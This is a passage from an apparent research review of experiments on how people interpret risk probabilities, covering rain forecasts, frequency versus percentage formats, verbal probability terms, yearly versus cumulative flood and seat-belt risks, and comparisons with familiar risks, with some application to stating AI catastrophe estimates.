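Gigerenzer and colleagues conclude that experts should always name the reference class. They give the anecdote of a psychiatrist who told patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. When the psychiatrist instead said that three to five of every ten patients have such a problem, patients seemed less anxious.

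The rain survey showed that people misread a forecast that names no reference class, but it did not test whether naming one would help. Juanchich and Sirota (2015) tested this in *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, using two studies with 1,337 people in Britain and the United States. Naming the class improved people's answers only when the forecast also made clear which area it covered. Naming a class therefore can't make up for an unclear event, so a speaker who names one for "AI catastrophe" still has to say what counts as a catastrophe.

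Some of the apparent confusion about rain forecasts comes from the researchers' questions. In a 1980 study of 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, mostly students, only 3% chose the answer that the percentage referred to time, and 3% that it referred to area. Nearly everyone else chose one of two longer answers, one about rain at a particular point and the other about rain somewhere in the area. In a 2008 American survey, 29% answered one question about a rain forecast correctly and 19% answered a differently worded one correctly, but only 7% got both right.

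*Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018), also by Juanchich and Sirota, suggests that people find the phrase "days like tomorrow" hard to understand. Of 92 Americans who rated it, 34% called it absolutely incomprehensible. Juanchich and Sirota wrote an alternative answer based on how forecasters work. A weather service runs its computer model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the chance of rain comes mainly from the share of runs in which it rains. The new answer was that it will rain "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts". Among people who chose one of the listed answers, 67% picked it, compared with 53% who had picked the "days" answer in an earlier study.

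That gain is probably smaller than it looks. The two figures come from separate studies, so people were not randomly assigned to a wording. In a pilot with 121 people, 29% thought the new wording referred to a number of forecasters. The main study did not offer "30% of forecasters" as an answer, so some people who chose the "correct" answer may have been thinking of forecasters' opinions. A second question gives firmer grounds for optimism because it left out the reference class and asked only what was certain. Of the 114 participants, 73% recognized that it might not rain at all.

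Stating the chance that an event won't happen, as well as the chance that it will, may also help, and it doesn't require a reference class. In a small study that Juanchich and Sirota cite, about 64% of 33 people correctly interpreted forecasts that gave both the chance of rain and the chance of no rain. Similarly, "a 10% chance that everyone dies and a 90% chance that this does not happen" is hard to mistake for a prediction that a tenth of humanity will die.

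### Percentages and frequencies

In *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020) reviewed 327 studies for American weather forecasters and concluded that whether frequencies, such as "3 in 10", or percentages work better depends on the task and the risk. Gigerenzer's work is often taken as an argument for frequencies, but Joslyn and Nichols (2009) found that people understood a weather forecast better as a probability ("10% chance") than as a frequency ("1 time in 10"). Raftery (2014) describes their research, done at the University of Washington, in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*.

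One likely reason for the conflict is that many comparisons change two things at once. "Three in ten patients" names a class, while "a 30% chance" does not, so the frequency may do better only because it contains more information. Ripberger and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which frequencies reduced errors, but the advantage largely disappeared once the researchers held the reference class constant. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013), a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, also distinguishes formats by whether they name a class. It recommends both "every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" and the same sentence with "10%". It warns against "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which has no class. By this standard, "1 time in 10" is little better than "10%", because it doesn't name a class either.

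Frequencies help most when people have to combine several probabilities. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy people. Physicians given percentages like these often misjudge what a positive result means. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026), a review of how to explain the risk of broken bones, reports that they do dramatically better with natural frequencies, which are counts within a single group. In this example, 10 of 1,000 people have the disease and 9 of those 10 test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 healthy people. Physicians then only have to add 9 and 89 to see that 9 of the 98 people with positive results are ill.

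A forecast of a 10% chance of high winds requires no such calculation, so stating it as a frequency doesn't simplify anything. A frequency may even make the forecast harder to use, because someone deciding about tomorrow has to picture a whole set of days. Raftery reports that in related experiments the format mattered much less than whether the wording fitted the decision. People deciding whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots made few errors when given the probability of winds above 20 knots, but far more when given the probability of winds below 20 knots, which is the same information.

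These explanations are compatible, and together they account for most of the disagreement. They also suggest that frequencies could help explain AI risk. The invented 10% estimate from earlier resembles the medical test. It combines an 80% chance of a transition this decade with a 12.5% chance that the transition ends badly. Out of 1,000 imagined decades, 800 contain the transition, and 100 of those 800 contain a catastrophe. A listener can then see that the 12.5% applies only to the 800.

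People's own sense of which format is clear is a weaker guide. In the trial reported in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (2025), 329 people saw medical test results in two formats. They rated natural frequencies much easier to understand than odds, but judged the test more accurate when they saw the odds. A format can therefore change both how easily people follow a number and how much they trust the evidence behind it.

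### Risks written as "1 in X"

The expressions 5%, 5 in 100, 50 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 all describe the same risk. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021) found that people judged the risk to be higher with each successive format. Compared with percentages, perceived risk was 11 points higher for "x in 100", 13 for "x in 1,000" and 30 for "1 in x". The usual explanation is that people notice the first number and neglect the second. This would explain why 50 in 1,000 seems worse than 5 in 100, but not why 1 in 20, which has the smallest first number, seems worst. The effect may weaken for very small risks, and the smallest in this experiment was 0.1%.

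The ratings measured how large a risk seemed, which is closer to worry than to understanding. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* (2024) also measured perceived size. The odds that people would call a rise in immigration "high" or "very high" were two to four times greater with "1 in X" than with percentages. Ripberger and colleagues describe an experiment in which pregnant women thought a risk was higher when they saw it as "1 in X" than as a frequency with larger numbers, but understood it no better.

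This makes "1 in X" tempting for anyone who wants to raise the alarm. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, advise communicators to decide first whether they mean to inform or to persuade. Persuasion is judged by what people do, but informing is judged by whether they understand what the number means. A format that makes a risk feel larger without making it clearer does not inform them any better.

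The "1 in X" format also makes comparisons harder. Schneider and colleagues warn that readers who compare 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may take the larger number for the larger risk. The limits on natural extinction risk are easy to misread in this way, because 1 in 870,000 a year is a far smaller risk than 1 in 14,000. A common denominator makes the order obvious, at about 1 in a million and about 71 in a million. Return periods have the same weakness, since a 500-year flood is rarer than a 100-year flood despite the larger number.

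For risks below 1%, Schneider and colleagues still see a case for frequencies, because percentages then need decimals. They suggest giving both forms, with the same denominator throughout. In one survey, however, asking people to give their own estimates of extinction risk as "1 in X" lowered those estimates by orders of magnitude.

### Words and numbers

Many organizations avoid choosing a number format by expressing probabilities in words. NATO's table for intelligence reports defines "likely" as 60–90% and "unlikely" as 10–40%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested how well such a table works with 1,202 adults in the United States and Canada. Participants saw the table and then read an analyst's forecast that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or, in another version, that half would die. The forecast gave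 its probability as a word, a range of percentages or both. While it was still on the screen, participants used a slider to show what probability they thought the analyst meant.

The results below are for the 902 people who saw the table with its percentages. Some others saw only a list of words.

| | Word only | Word and range | Range only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate fell within NATO's range | 40% | 69% | 69% |
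| Average share of a person's own range that lay within NATO's | 40% | 72% | 75% |
| Best estimate was exactly 50% | 23% | 5.5% | 2.6% |

With words alone, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both at or near 50%, so the typical participant barely distinguished them. People who looked at the table again just before answering did better, but still worse than those who saw percentages. Whether the forecast mentioned survival or death made no difference.

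This experiment measured only whether readers understood the size of the probability the writer had in mind. They clearly did better with numbers. But the people who saw numbers had little to do except read them off the screen, and about three in ten still gave a best estimate outside the range shown. Some may have been careless with the slider. Even so, no format is likely to bring a general audience close to full agreement.

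The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but Juanchich (2024), in a set of lecture slides, cites a finding that only about 6% of people read it that way. According to Mandel and Irwin, readers of IPCC sentences did better when the numbers appeared beside each phrase than when they had to look them up in a table, and a later study in 24 countries confirmed this.

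It is less clear whether to keep the word once the number is there. Ripberger and colleagues and Schneider and colleagues recommend using both, partly because many people like having both. Mandel and Irwin found no benefit from adding the word. They also cite an experiment on cancer treatment in which people overestimated the chance of a side effect far more when it was described as "common (up to 1 in 10)" than when it was described only as "up to 1 in 10".

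Describing probabilities in words seems especially risky for rare and terrible outcomes. People tend to assign a higher probability to the same phrase when the event is worse. Ripberger and colleagues illustrate this with a reader who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1–5% and a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10–15%. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* (2020), people who saw only words gave higher and less accurate estimates than people who saw words with numbers, and the gap was widest for low probabilities. An official who calls extinction "unlikely" to reassure people may leave them with a much higher estimate than the official's own.

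Words can change decisions even when people translate them correctly. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) gave 200 people in Britain lottery tickets that could win 200 pence and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell. Some saw the chance of winning as a percentage and others as an IPCC phrase. People who saw "likely" and understood it as about 75% asked for about 23 pence less than people who saw "75%". The difference was about 14 pence at 50%, and there was no clear difference at 1%, 25% or 99%. Bodenberger and Thommes attribute the lower prices to a dislike of ambiguity, since people who guess a phrase's meaning correctly still don't know they are right.

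The experiment measured choices, not understanding or worry, and only 51 people saw percentages. It involved a chance to win, so it can't show whether vague words make people more or less willing to accept a danger. In both groups, people wanted about 75 pence for a ticket with a 1% chance of winning, which is worth 2 pence on average. This result may matter more for catastrophic risk, because even a precise number did not lead people to treat a small probability as small.

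### Tests on professionals

The evidence on officials, doctors and analysts is patchier than the evidence on the public. The physicians who struggled with test results were interpreting numbers in their own field. Ripberger and colleagues also cite a 2019 study of emergency managers, who plan for storms and other disasters. Nearly two-thirds of the managers chose the option that avoided risk when the researchers described a severe weather decision in terms of what could be saved, and fewer did when the description emphasized losses. The wording affected the managers' choices despite their expertise, but the study measured decisions, so it doesn't show whether they misunderstood the probabilities.

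Mandel and Irwin used a realistic intelligence forecast, but their participants were members of the public. Analysts who work with NATO's table every day may know its ranges far better. The policymakers who read their reports may be more like the participants, especially if they seldom look at the table.

Professionals also tend to choose the format that serves their audience worse. In several experiments, senders preferred to state probabilities in words, while recipients preferred numbers. Mandel and Irwin mention that 99.9% of the probability forecasts in one sample of US National Weather Service tweets used words. Juanchich reports in her slides that family doctors also prefer words, and suggests this is because most situations don't allow a precise estimate on a scale from 0 to 100. Forecasters of AI catastrophe could give the same reason, but a range such as "5% to 20%" would express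 that imprecision without leaving readers to guess what "unlikely" means.

### From rain to a risk taken once

Rain recurs, which limits how far the findings apply to extinction. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend telling the public that a 30% chance of rain means at least a trace of rain falls in 3 of every 10 cases in which meteorologists make this prediction. The reference class is the meteorologists' own record of forecasts, which anyone can check against the weather, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes.

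A speaker could instead ask people to imagine repetitions: "Of 100 ways the next ten years could go, AI kills everyone in 10." A young woman in Athens explained the rain forecast this way, unprompted: "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." Her reference class is imagined versions of tomorrow rather than other days like it, and the event stays all-or-nothing because in each version it either rains or stays dry.

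The "ensemble" wording in *Not as gloomy as we thought* comes closest to testing this idea. It refers to simulated repetitions rather than real ones, and people chose it more often than "days like tomorrow". But a weather service runs those simulations and can check them against the next day's weather, whereas no model produces 100 trustworthy runs of the coming decade with advanced AI. "10 of 100 futures" would be one person's 10% rewritten as a count, and a reader could easily think someone had counted. The wording might therefore help people see what the figure refers to but mislead them about its basis. None of these experiments presented a one-time catastrophe in this form, so both effects remain untested.

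## Experiments on yearly and long-run risk

A 1% chance of a flood each year is the same risk as a 26% chance of at least one flood in thirty years, but people react to the two figures differently. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on drivers and on people deciding whether to insure against floods.

### Seat belts, per trip and per lifetime

The idea of stating a risk over a longer period goes back at least to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in 1978. Their paper *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* tried to explain why few American motorists wore seat belts although most knew that belts worked. They estimated that about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Almost every trip without a belt ends safely, which rewards drivers for not wearing one. But the average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in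 fifty years of driving. Over that many trips, the chance of a fatal accident is about 1%, and that of at least one disabling injury is about 33%.

Slovic and colleagues tested both sets of figures on 79 people, mostly students, recruited through an advertisement in the University of Oregon newspaper. Of those who saw the risks per trip, 10% thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of those who saw the lifetime risks expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the per-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

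A serious flaw in the experiment is that each group also read an argument to match its numbers. The per-trip group read that wearing belts was "just not necessary", and the lifetime group that it was "quite important", so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the numbers rather than the arguments. People also reported only what they intended to do, and Slovic and colleagues had no assurance that the new attitudes would last through many more safe trips.

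Their explanation for the effect, which has better support, is that people can't worry about everything, so they ignore dangers whose probability seems close to zero, however bad the outcome. In an earlier experiment, Slovic and colleagues had people run an imaginary farm and decide whether to insure it against five natural hazards. Each hazard carried the same average loss, and each policy cost $500. Of the players, 73% insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980, but only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, enough to lose the farm. If people dismiss a danger because its probability is low, describing the damage more vividly may not help, whereas stating the risk over a longer period makes the probability look larger.

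### Return periods and the flood that is "due"

Return periods also attach a number of years to a rare danger, but many people take that number as the wait until the next event. In a 2026 article for the American Society of Civil Engineers, Ceyda Polatel, an engineer with the US Army Corps of Engineers, writes that after major storms in Florida, people often hear that the storm was a 1-in-500-year event and conclude, "so we are good for another 499 years". Calling a pandemic "once in a century" can lead to the same mistake.

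The American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages* describes two experiments that Margaret Grounds, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington ran on this misreading. In one, 243 college students saw a picture of a creek with flood levels marked. Some saw the levels labeled with return periods, some with the yearly percentage chance of a flood, and some only with the letters A, B and C. Half of each group learned that a flood had reached the 10-year level (or its equivalent) last year, and the other half that this had last happened ten years ago. All the students then marked on a line how likely they thought another such flood was.

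Students who saw return periods thought a flood was more likely if the last one was ten years ago, as if the next were due. Those who saw only letters thought a flood was more likely if there had been one last year. The date of the last flood mattered least to students who saw percentages. A second experiment with 803 people recruited online, designed to rule out effects of the picture, produced the same pattern. People who saw percentages still overestimated the risk, but by less than the other groups. Grounds and colleagues found that percentages conveyed the risk better than the alternatives and did not significantly reduce concern.

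The answers of the group that saw only letters are easier to defend than the word "bias" suggests. Someone who knows only that a creek flooded last year has some reason to think it floods often. Engineers reason similarly. In Polatel's example, a river gauge with 40 years of records measures a "500-year" flood. When engineers add that flood to the data, they may re-estimate it as a 200- or 300-year flood. A large flood can therefore be a good reason to raise the estimated risk, whereas people who think in return periods lower their estimate after one.

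Return periods may also distort survey answers. *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* reports a survey of people in flood-prone areas. Almost 15% of homeowners chose zero when offered categories of probability, while 28% answered that a flood would never reach their home when asked for a return period. Some of the additional people who answered "never" may have expected a flood once in many thousands of years and seen no practical difference. Even so, the share of people who seem to deny the risk altogether depends heavily on the format of the question.

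One way to correct the idea that floods come on a schedule is to show people random draws. *Drawing a better understanding of flood quantiles from a bag* (2023) describes a demonstration in which people draw marbles from a bag. Each draw stands for one year, and the marble's color shows how rare that year's flood is. Computer-simulated draws then confirm the earlier calculation that about a quarter of centuries have two or more "100-year" floods.

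### One year compared with thirty

In *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) report two studies in which people who were told the risk of flooding over a longer period, such as thirty years, perceived more danger than people who were told the risk for one year. The second study also showed that people's experience of flooding influenced how they interpreted the information. In a third study, people who had looked at photographs of flooded houses perceived more risk than a control group. The photographs did not show how often floods happen, so a rise in perceived risk does not prove that people understood a probability better.

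Strathie, Netto and colleagues (2017), in *How presentation format affects the interpretation of probabilistic flood risk information*, measured understanding separately, though with only thirty participants in Britain. Participants understood all the wordings well, but they understood the standard one, which gives the number of years per flood, least well. They generally rated the risk as greater when they saw a cumulative probability over a number of years than when they saw the probability of a single event. Such a small study is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the larger studies on both points.

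The effect also appears with earthquakes. Researchers described one earthquake risk in several ways, and people judged it greatest when the description gave a probability within a stated time, such as "a 10% chance of 1600 dead in 50 years". The risk seemed smaller when described as "1600 dead in 500 years", which implies the same average number of deaths.

Results from people who live with the risk are less consistent. Bell and Tobin (2007), in *Efficient and Effective?*, questioned residents of a flood-prone community, both inside and outside the official floodplain, about four descriptions of the same flood: a "100-year flood", a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year, a flood with a 26% chance of occurring in 30 years, and a flood risk map. They asked residents how uncertain the flood seemed, whether people needed protection and how concerned they were. They found a mismatch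 between how well the descriptions were understood and how well they persuaded. According to a summary by Focus on Floods, which places the interviews in Wimberley, Texas, the 1% wording conveyed uncertainty better than "100-year flood" but did less to encourage people to prepare.

Bell and Tobin also found potential problems with the 26% wording, and the Wimberley research led to a recommendation that officials stop using it. But in later surveys and focus groups in two floodplain towns in New York State, the 26% wording did best when the researchers considered understanding and persuasion together. People interpreted the messages very differently, and their own experience of floods influenced their views and behavior more than anything else. Together, the two results don't justify either banning the thirty-year figure or making it the standard.

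### Insurance decisions with money at stake

The most thorough test of longer periods is a series of six online experiments with 9,851 participants. In the basic version, each person started with $95 and could pay 45 cents or accept a 1% chance of losing $45. Some were told that the chance of a loss was 1% each time, and others that the chance of at least one loss in thirty plays was 26%. In most of the experiments, participants made this choice 15 times and learned after each round whether a loss had occurred. One person in every hundred, chosen by lottery, received real money based on their decisions.

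| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Rise in people choosing protection, compared with the one-period figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,076 | A plain gamble that did not mention floods | 11.7 points |
| 2 | 2,076 | The same choice, presented as flood insurance | 15.2 points |
| 3 | 1,587 | Losses carried over from round to round | 12.5 points |
| 4 | 1,728 | Participants came from flood-prone US counties | 5.7 points |
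| 5 | 1,081 | Periods of 5, 10, 30 or 200 years | 14.1 to 17.3 points |
| 6 | 2,303 | One decision, with the probability and the period varied separately | Depended on both |

The table gives the difference in the first round, before anyone had experienced a loss. The effect was smallest in the flood-prone counties, perhaps because 72% of people there bought insurance even when they saw only the yearly figure, which left fewer to persuade. In the third experiment, fewer people bought insurance when the premium was much higher, but showing the risk over the longer period increased purchases by about as much as it did at the lower price.

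In the first experiment, the share choosing protection fell by about one percentage point per round while no loss occurred, but it fell at the same rate in both groups, so the gap between them remained. The researchers had reason to expect the effect to fade, because people who see outcomes for themselves often stop paying attention to a stated probability.

The one exception came in the fourth experiment, where a flood struck in round four and the gap disappeared in round five. People who had insurance tended to drop it right after the flood, and the thirty-year group had more insured people to begin with. The gap returned in the last few rounds. Polatel notes that some real households also cancel their insurance after a large loss, as though they had "paid their dues". The experiments show that a longer period still has an effect after repeated feedback. But all the rounds took place in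 one session, so the results can't show whether someone would remember the thirty-year figure through fifteen annual renewals.

Longer periods did not keep increasing the effect. In the fifth experiment, people saw a 5% chance over 5 years, 10% over 10 years, 26% over 30 years or 87% over 200 years. All four led to more purchases than "1% in one year", but purchases did not clearly differ among the four, even though 87% is more than seventeen times 5%.

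The sixth experiment investigated why by combining five probabilities, from 1% to 87%, with periods of 10 or 200 years. Larger probabilities led more people to buy insurance, but the effect was weaker over 200 years. Over that period, people who saw 63% were 21 percentage points more likely to buy than people who saw 1%. Over 10 years, the difference was about twice as large. People therefore gave some weight to the period, which would explain why 87% over 200 years led no more people to buy than 5% over five years.

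People gave the length of the period much less weight than they should have. For probabilities below 50%, they behaved similarly whether the period was 10 or 200 years. A 26% chance over 10 years means about 3% a year, and a 26% chance over 200 years means about 0.15% a year. The yearly risk is about twenty times greater in the first case, yet about as many people insured against the second.

For very small risks, a moderately longer period may not be enough, because an annual risk of 0.1% is still only about 1% over ten years. In the sixth experiment, fewer than 40% of people bought insurance against a 1% chance over ten years, compared with more than 55% for a 10% chance. Over 200 years, the 0.1% risk becomes 18%, and the researchers suggest using periods this long for very rare events. But most participants in three of the experiments said they preferred a period of ten years or less,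 and 200 years is longer than anyone will own a house.

People can also treat a stated period as an expiry date. Those who saw the 5-year figure bought noticeably less insurance just after round five, and those who saw the 10-year figure did the same just after round ten. Some seem to have thought they were safe once the period had passed without a flood. Expecting a flood to be "due" after a run of dry years is the opposite mistake, since dry years do not change a steady 1% risk.

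### Better understanding or a push

The best argument that giving risks over longer periods informs people is that most can't work out the cumulative figure themselves. De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues note in *Cumulative risk judgments and choice* that people often fail to account for how repeated exposure adds up. Estimates of cumulative flood risk tend to fall into two groups, one far too low and the other moderately too high, and people in the low group take more risks when they choose insurance. Telling them that the thirty-year chance is 26% gives them a fact they lacked, and for someone with a thirty-year mortgage it is more relevant than the risk for a single year. Polatel recommends the phrase "about a 1 in 4 chance of flooding during a 30-year mortgage" for this reason.

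But a rise in insurance purchases doesn't show that people have understood the fact. In the basic experiment, insurance cost 45 cents, exactly the average loss from a 1% chance of losing $45, so buying and not buying were both reasonable. The longer wording gave the chance of a loss over thirty rounds but the price of protection for only one. Protection for all thirty cost $13.50, which is also the average loss over thirty rounds, so a person who bought because 26% looked large next to 45 cents was not getting better value. The seat belt figures have the same problem, because a driver who considers the risk over 40,000 trips should also count the effort of fastening the belt 40,000 times. That effort is still worth making for a much lower chance of death.

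The fourth experiment tested the two explanations against each other by giving some people both figures. If the 26% worked only by making people guess too high a yearly risk, showing the 1% beside it should have removed the effect. Averaged over all rounds, purchases among people who saw both figures were about 3 points higher than with the yearly figure alone and about 2 points lower than with the thirty-year figure alone. This suggests the thirty-year figure works partly by informing people and partly by misleading them about the yearly risk. However, the researchers ran this analysis only after a stricter one had found no clear differences, so the split is uncertain.

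The similar response to 26% over 10 years and over 200 years is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the framing persuades people rather than informing them. People who understood both the percentage and the period would not treat those two risks as nearly the same. In Bell and Tobin's interviews, wording that persuaded people did not necessarily help them understand, or vice versa. A speaker who wants to inform should therefore choose a period the listener already has a reason to care about, and give the yearly figure with it.

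### When the danger does not repeat

These experiments all concern recurring hazards, and most assume that the risk is constant and independent from one year or trip to the next. Some AI risks may be roughly like this, such as the yearly chance that someone uses AI to make a biological weapon. The seat belt argument applies directly to those risks. If each new model release had an independent one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, a company looking at one release at a time might dismiss the risk, but the chance of at least one disaster over a hundred releases would be about 9.5%.

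People probably also pay little attention to the period when judging one-time risks, because this tendency concerns how they read a percentage and a number of years together. Hubinger's "more than 10% within the next decade" would probably cause less concern if it were rewritten as about 1% a year, although the average risk over the decade would be the same. Listeners may also react similarly to a 10% risk over ten years and a 10% risk over a century. No experiment has tested this with extinction, where the size of the outcome might outweigh any effect of the wording.

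A one-time risk does not compound over the years as a yearly risk does. In the marble demonstration, each year adds another draw from the bag, but a transition that humanity goes through once is a single draw, however many years people wait for it. An official who followed the flood researchers' advice and compounded such a risk over a century would therefore overstate the danger.

The meaning of a safe period also changes. People who have come safely through a one-time transition would be right to think the danger had passed, unlike flood insurance buyers who thought so after five dry years. But if the decade passes safely only because nobody has yet built the AI system in question, a listener who remembers just "10% within the next decade" could relax right before the dangerous period begins.

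## Experiments on comparing a new risk with familiar ones

Another way to convey the size of an unfamiliar risk is to compare it with a familiar one, such as driving or smoking, called the comparison risk. Most people have a rough sense of how dangerous cigarettes are, but few have any feel for 0.23 deaths in a million. Scientists began recommending such comparisons in the 1960s, and a 1975 American study of nuclear reactors included a table of them. But an editorial in *Nature* called them "the kindergarten of risk" in 1978, after Lord Rothschild had promoted them on British television.

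### A ranking for plant managers

Much of the later research tests the advice in *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 1988), a manual that the Chemical Manufacturers Association commissioned for managers who had to explain factory emissions to the neighbors. Covello, Slovic and Sandman sorted 14 kinds of comparison into five ranks by how acceptable they expected the public to find them. Their examples concern a plant that emits ethylene oxide, a gas that can cause cancer, in a town of 3,500 people.

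| Rank | What the manager compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most acceptable) | The same risk at two times, the risk and an official standard, or different estimates of the risk | Emissions are half the level that the US Environmental Protection Agency permits |
| 2 | Acting and not acting, alternative solutions, or the same risk in different places | The only known substitute chemical carries a risk 50 times higher |
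| 3 | Average and peak risk, or one cause of a disease and all its causes | About 875 of the 3,500 residents will get cancer at some time anyway |
| 4 | The risk and its costs or benefits, workers and neighbors, other risks from the same plant, or another specific cause of the disease | A yearly chest X-ray carries twice the cancer risk |
| 5 (rarely acceptable) | Unrelated risks | The risk of death from lightning is at least 140 times greater |

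The ranking was based on experience rather than experiments. The comparisons at the top seem relevant even to skeptical listeners, while those at the bottom seem like an attempt to decide for the audience what it should accept. The manual's classic bad example is a manager who tells a public meeting that the plant is less dangerous than driving to the meeting. The audience takes this to mean that the emissions must be more acceptable than driving, and that people who drive have lost their right to object. Covello and colleagues call this argument false because it ignores most of what people care about in a risk. People choose to drive, benefit from the trip, are used to driving and have some control over it. The plant's emissions may be new to them, frightening and beyond their control, and might harm many people at once.

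Research on how people perceive risks gives this objection some support. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated a 1978 study in which people rated 30 activities and technologies. They recruited 83 Americans online and told those who rated risk to consider the risk of dying. Nuclear power scored 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure far more people every year. Two qualities, dread and uncertainty, explained the pattern of the ratings, and a comparison based only on deaths omits both. But participants were told to judge the risk of dying, so dread may have distorted their estimates, and a comparison of deaths could correct that.

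The manual's main example also confuses a yearly risk with a 70-year total. Covello and colleagues introduce the plant's risk as 0.007 extra cancers per 3,500 people *per year*, but several of their sample statements treat 0.007 as the total over 70 years. If the yearly figure is right, the town could expect about half an extra cancer over 70 years. A manager who picked the wrong version would get every comparison wrong by a factor of 70, whatever its rank.

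### Whether the public agrees with the ranking

In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) asked four diverse groups to judge 14 of the manual's sample statements. Participants imagined that a friend who managed the plant in a distant town wanted advice on what to tell residents. They scored each statement on seven measures, including how clear and how reassuring it was. The scores did not correlate with the manual's ranking, and comparisons of unrelated risks scored fairly well.

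Slovic, Kraus and Covello, two of whom had co-written the manual, replied the same year in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). They called the result surprising and accepted that critics of unrelated comparisons, themselves included, might have been wrong. They still urged caution because the scenario was calm and friendly, and they expected unrelated comparisons to do worse with an angry or distrustful audience. The statement about unrelated risks was also unusually modest, since it included the caveat that its purpose was "only to put the risk in context".

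Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, repeated the test with more than 200 New Jersey residents and added a more contentious scenario, in which the plant was in the participant's own town, its safety was in dispute and the manager was a stranger. The scores did not match the manual's ranking in either scenario, even among participants who said the scenario made them angry or who lived near industry.

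Some of the manual's statements contain more than a comparison. In one, the manager promises further cuts in emissions and gives out a home telephone number, which might win people over whatever the numbers are. Johnson (2004), in *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims*, tested ten statements, revised to leave out such extras, on 303 people, and the ranking failed again. All ten got positive average scores, but individuals disagreed widely about which were best, so even a comparison that scores well on average may annoy part of an audience.

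The manual's warning about unrelated risks may still be right for public meetings. Before running these surveys, Johnson held two focus groups with 22 people in total. *Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons* (Johnson, 2003), a summary of the whole project for New Jersey's environmental agency, reports that participants disliked comparisons of industrial risks with smoking or driving. They wanted to compare like with like, such as tap water with bottled water, and preferred comparisons that would help them make their own decisions. Johnson suggests that people may react better to an unrelated comparison on paper than in person, but describes the evidence for this as scanty and anecdotal. Peter Sandman, who co-wrote the manual, later conceded that research had not supported all of its "seat-of-the-pants conclusions", but he stood by the advice on the worst comparisons.

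An experiment on vaccine intentions gives another reason to doubt that related comparisons always work better. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* describes a randomized experiment in which people read about the risk of a hypothetical vaccine. Without any comparison, 65% said they would take it. Adding the death rate from motor vehicles raised this by 2.4 percentage points, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. Adding the death rate from COVID-19, the disease the vaccine would prevent, raised it by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers had expected the COVID-19 comparison to work better because the disease was more relevant and deadlier. The two effects are too close to show that the unrelated comparison was better. Simply calling the risk "very low" did at least as well as either comparison, raising intentions by 3 points.

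None of these results shows that a comparison helped anyone understand a risk. Roth and Johnson mostly measured how much people liked the statements, and the vaccine trial measured what people intended to do.

### The asbestos trial

Slovic and colleagues included an experiment of their own in their reply. They recruited 117 people through a community newspaper to act as jurors in a mock trial. A company had supplied asbestos insulation for a school, and the jurors had to decide whether it had exposed students and staff to an unreasonable risk of disease. All the jurors read that three years at the school raised a student's lifetime risk of death by 0.23 in a million. Some also saw this table:

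| Activity | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|
| Smoking a pack a day for 20 years | 88,000 |
| Drinking one diet soft drink with saccharin a day for a lifetime | 170 |
| Chest X-rays | 41 |
| Eating four tablespoons of peanut butter a day | 11 |
| Living in a brick house | 4 |
| Attending the school for three years | 0.23 |

The table came with a statement by a fictitious defense expert, Dr. Davis, who had "no concern" about anyone, including family, attending the school. One group also read a reply by Dr. Stewart, an expert for the school. The jurors then rated the risk from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high) and gave a verdict.

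| What the jurors saw | Jurors | Average perceived risk | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The figure, the table and Davis's statement | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| All of that and Stewart's criticism | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

By itself, a risk of less than one in four million seemed close to moderate. The table and Davis's statement made it seem smaller, but Stewart's criticism canceled the effect completely. Slovic and colleagues found this remarkable because the table showed that the school was much safer than things people do every day.

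But Davis offered an opinion as well as an explanation, so the experiment has the same weakness as the seat belt study, where each set of numbers came with an argument. A follow-up with the first group helps separate the effect of the numbers from that of the argument. After giving their answers, these 30 jurors saw the table and answered again. Twenty-one lowered their risk rating and nobody raised it, but only two changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty, and the share of guilty verdicts fell from 54% to 45%. The table made the risk look smaller to most of these jurors but seldom changed their view of whether the risk was reasonable, although some may have wanted to stick to their first verdict.

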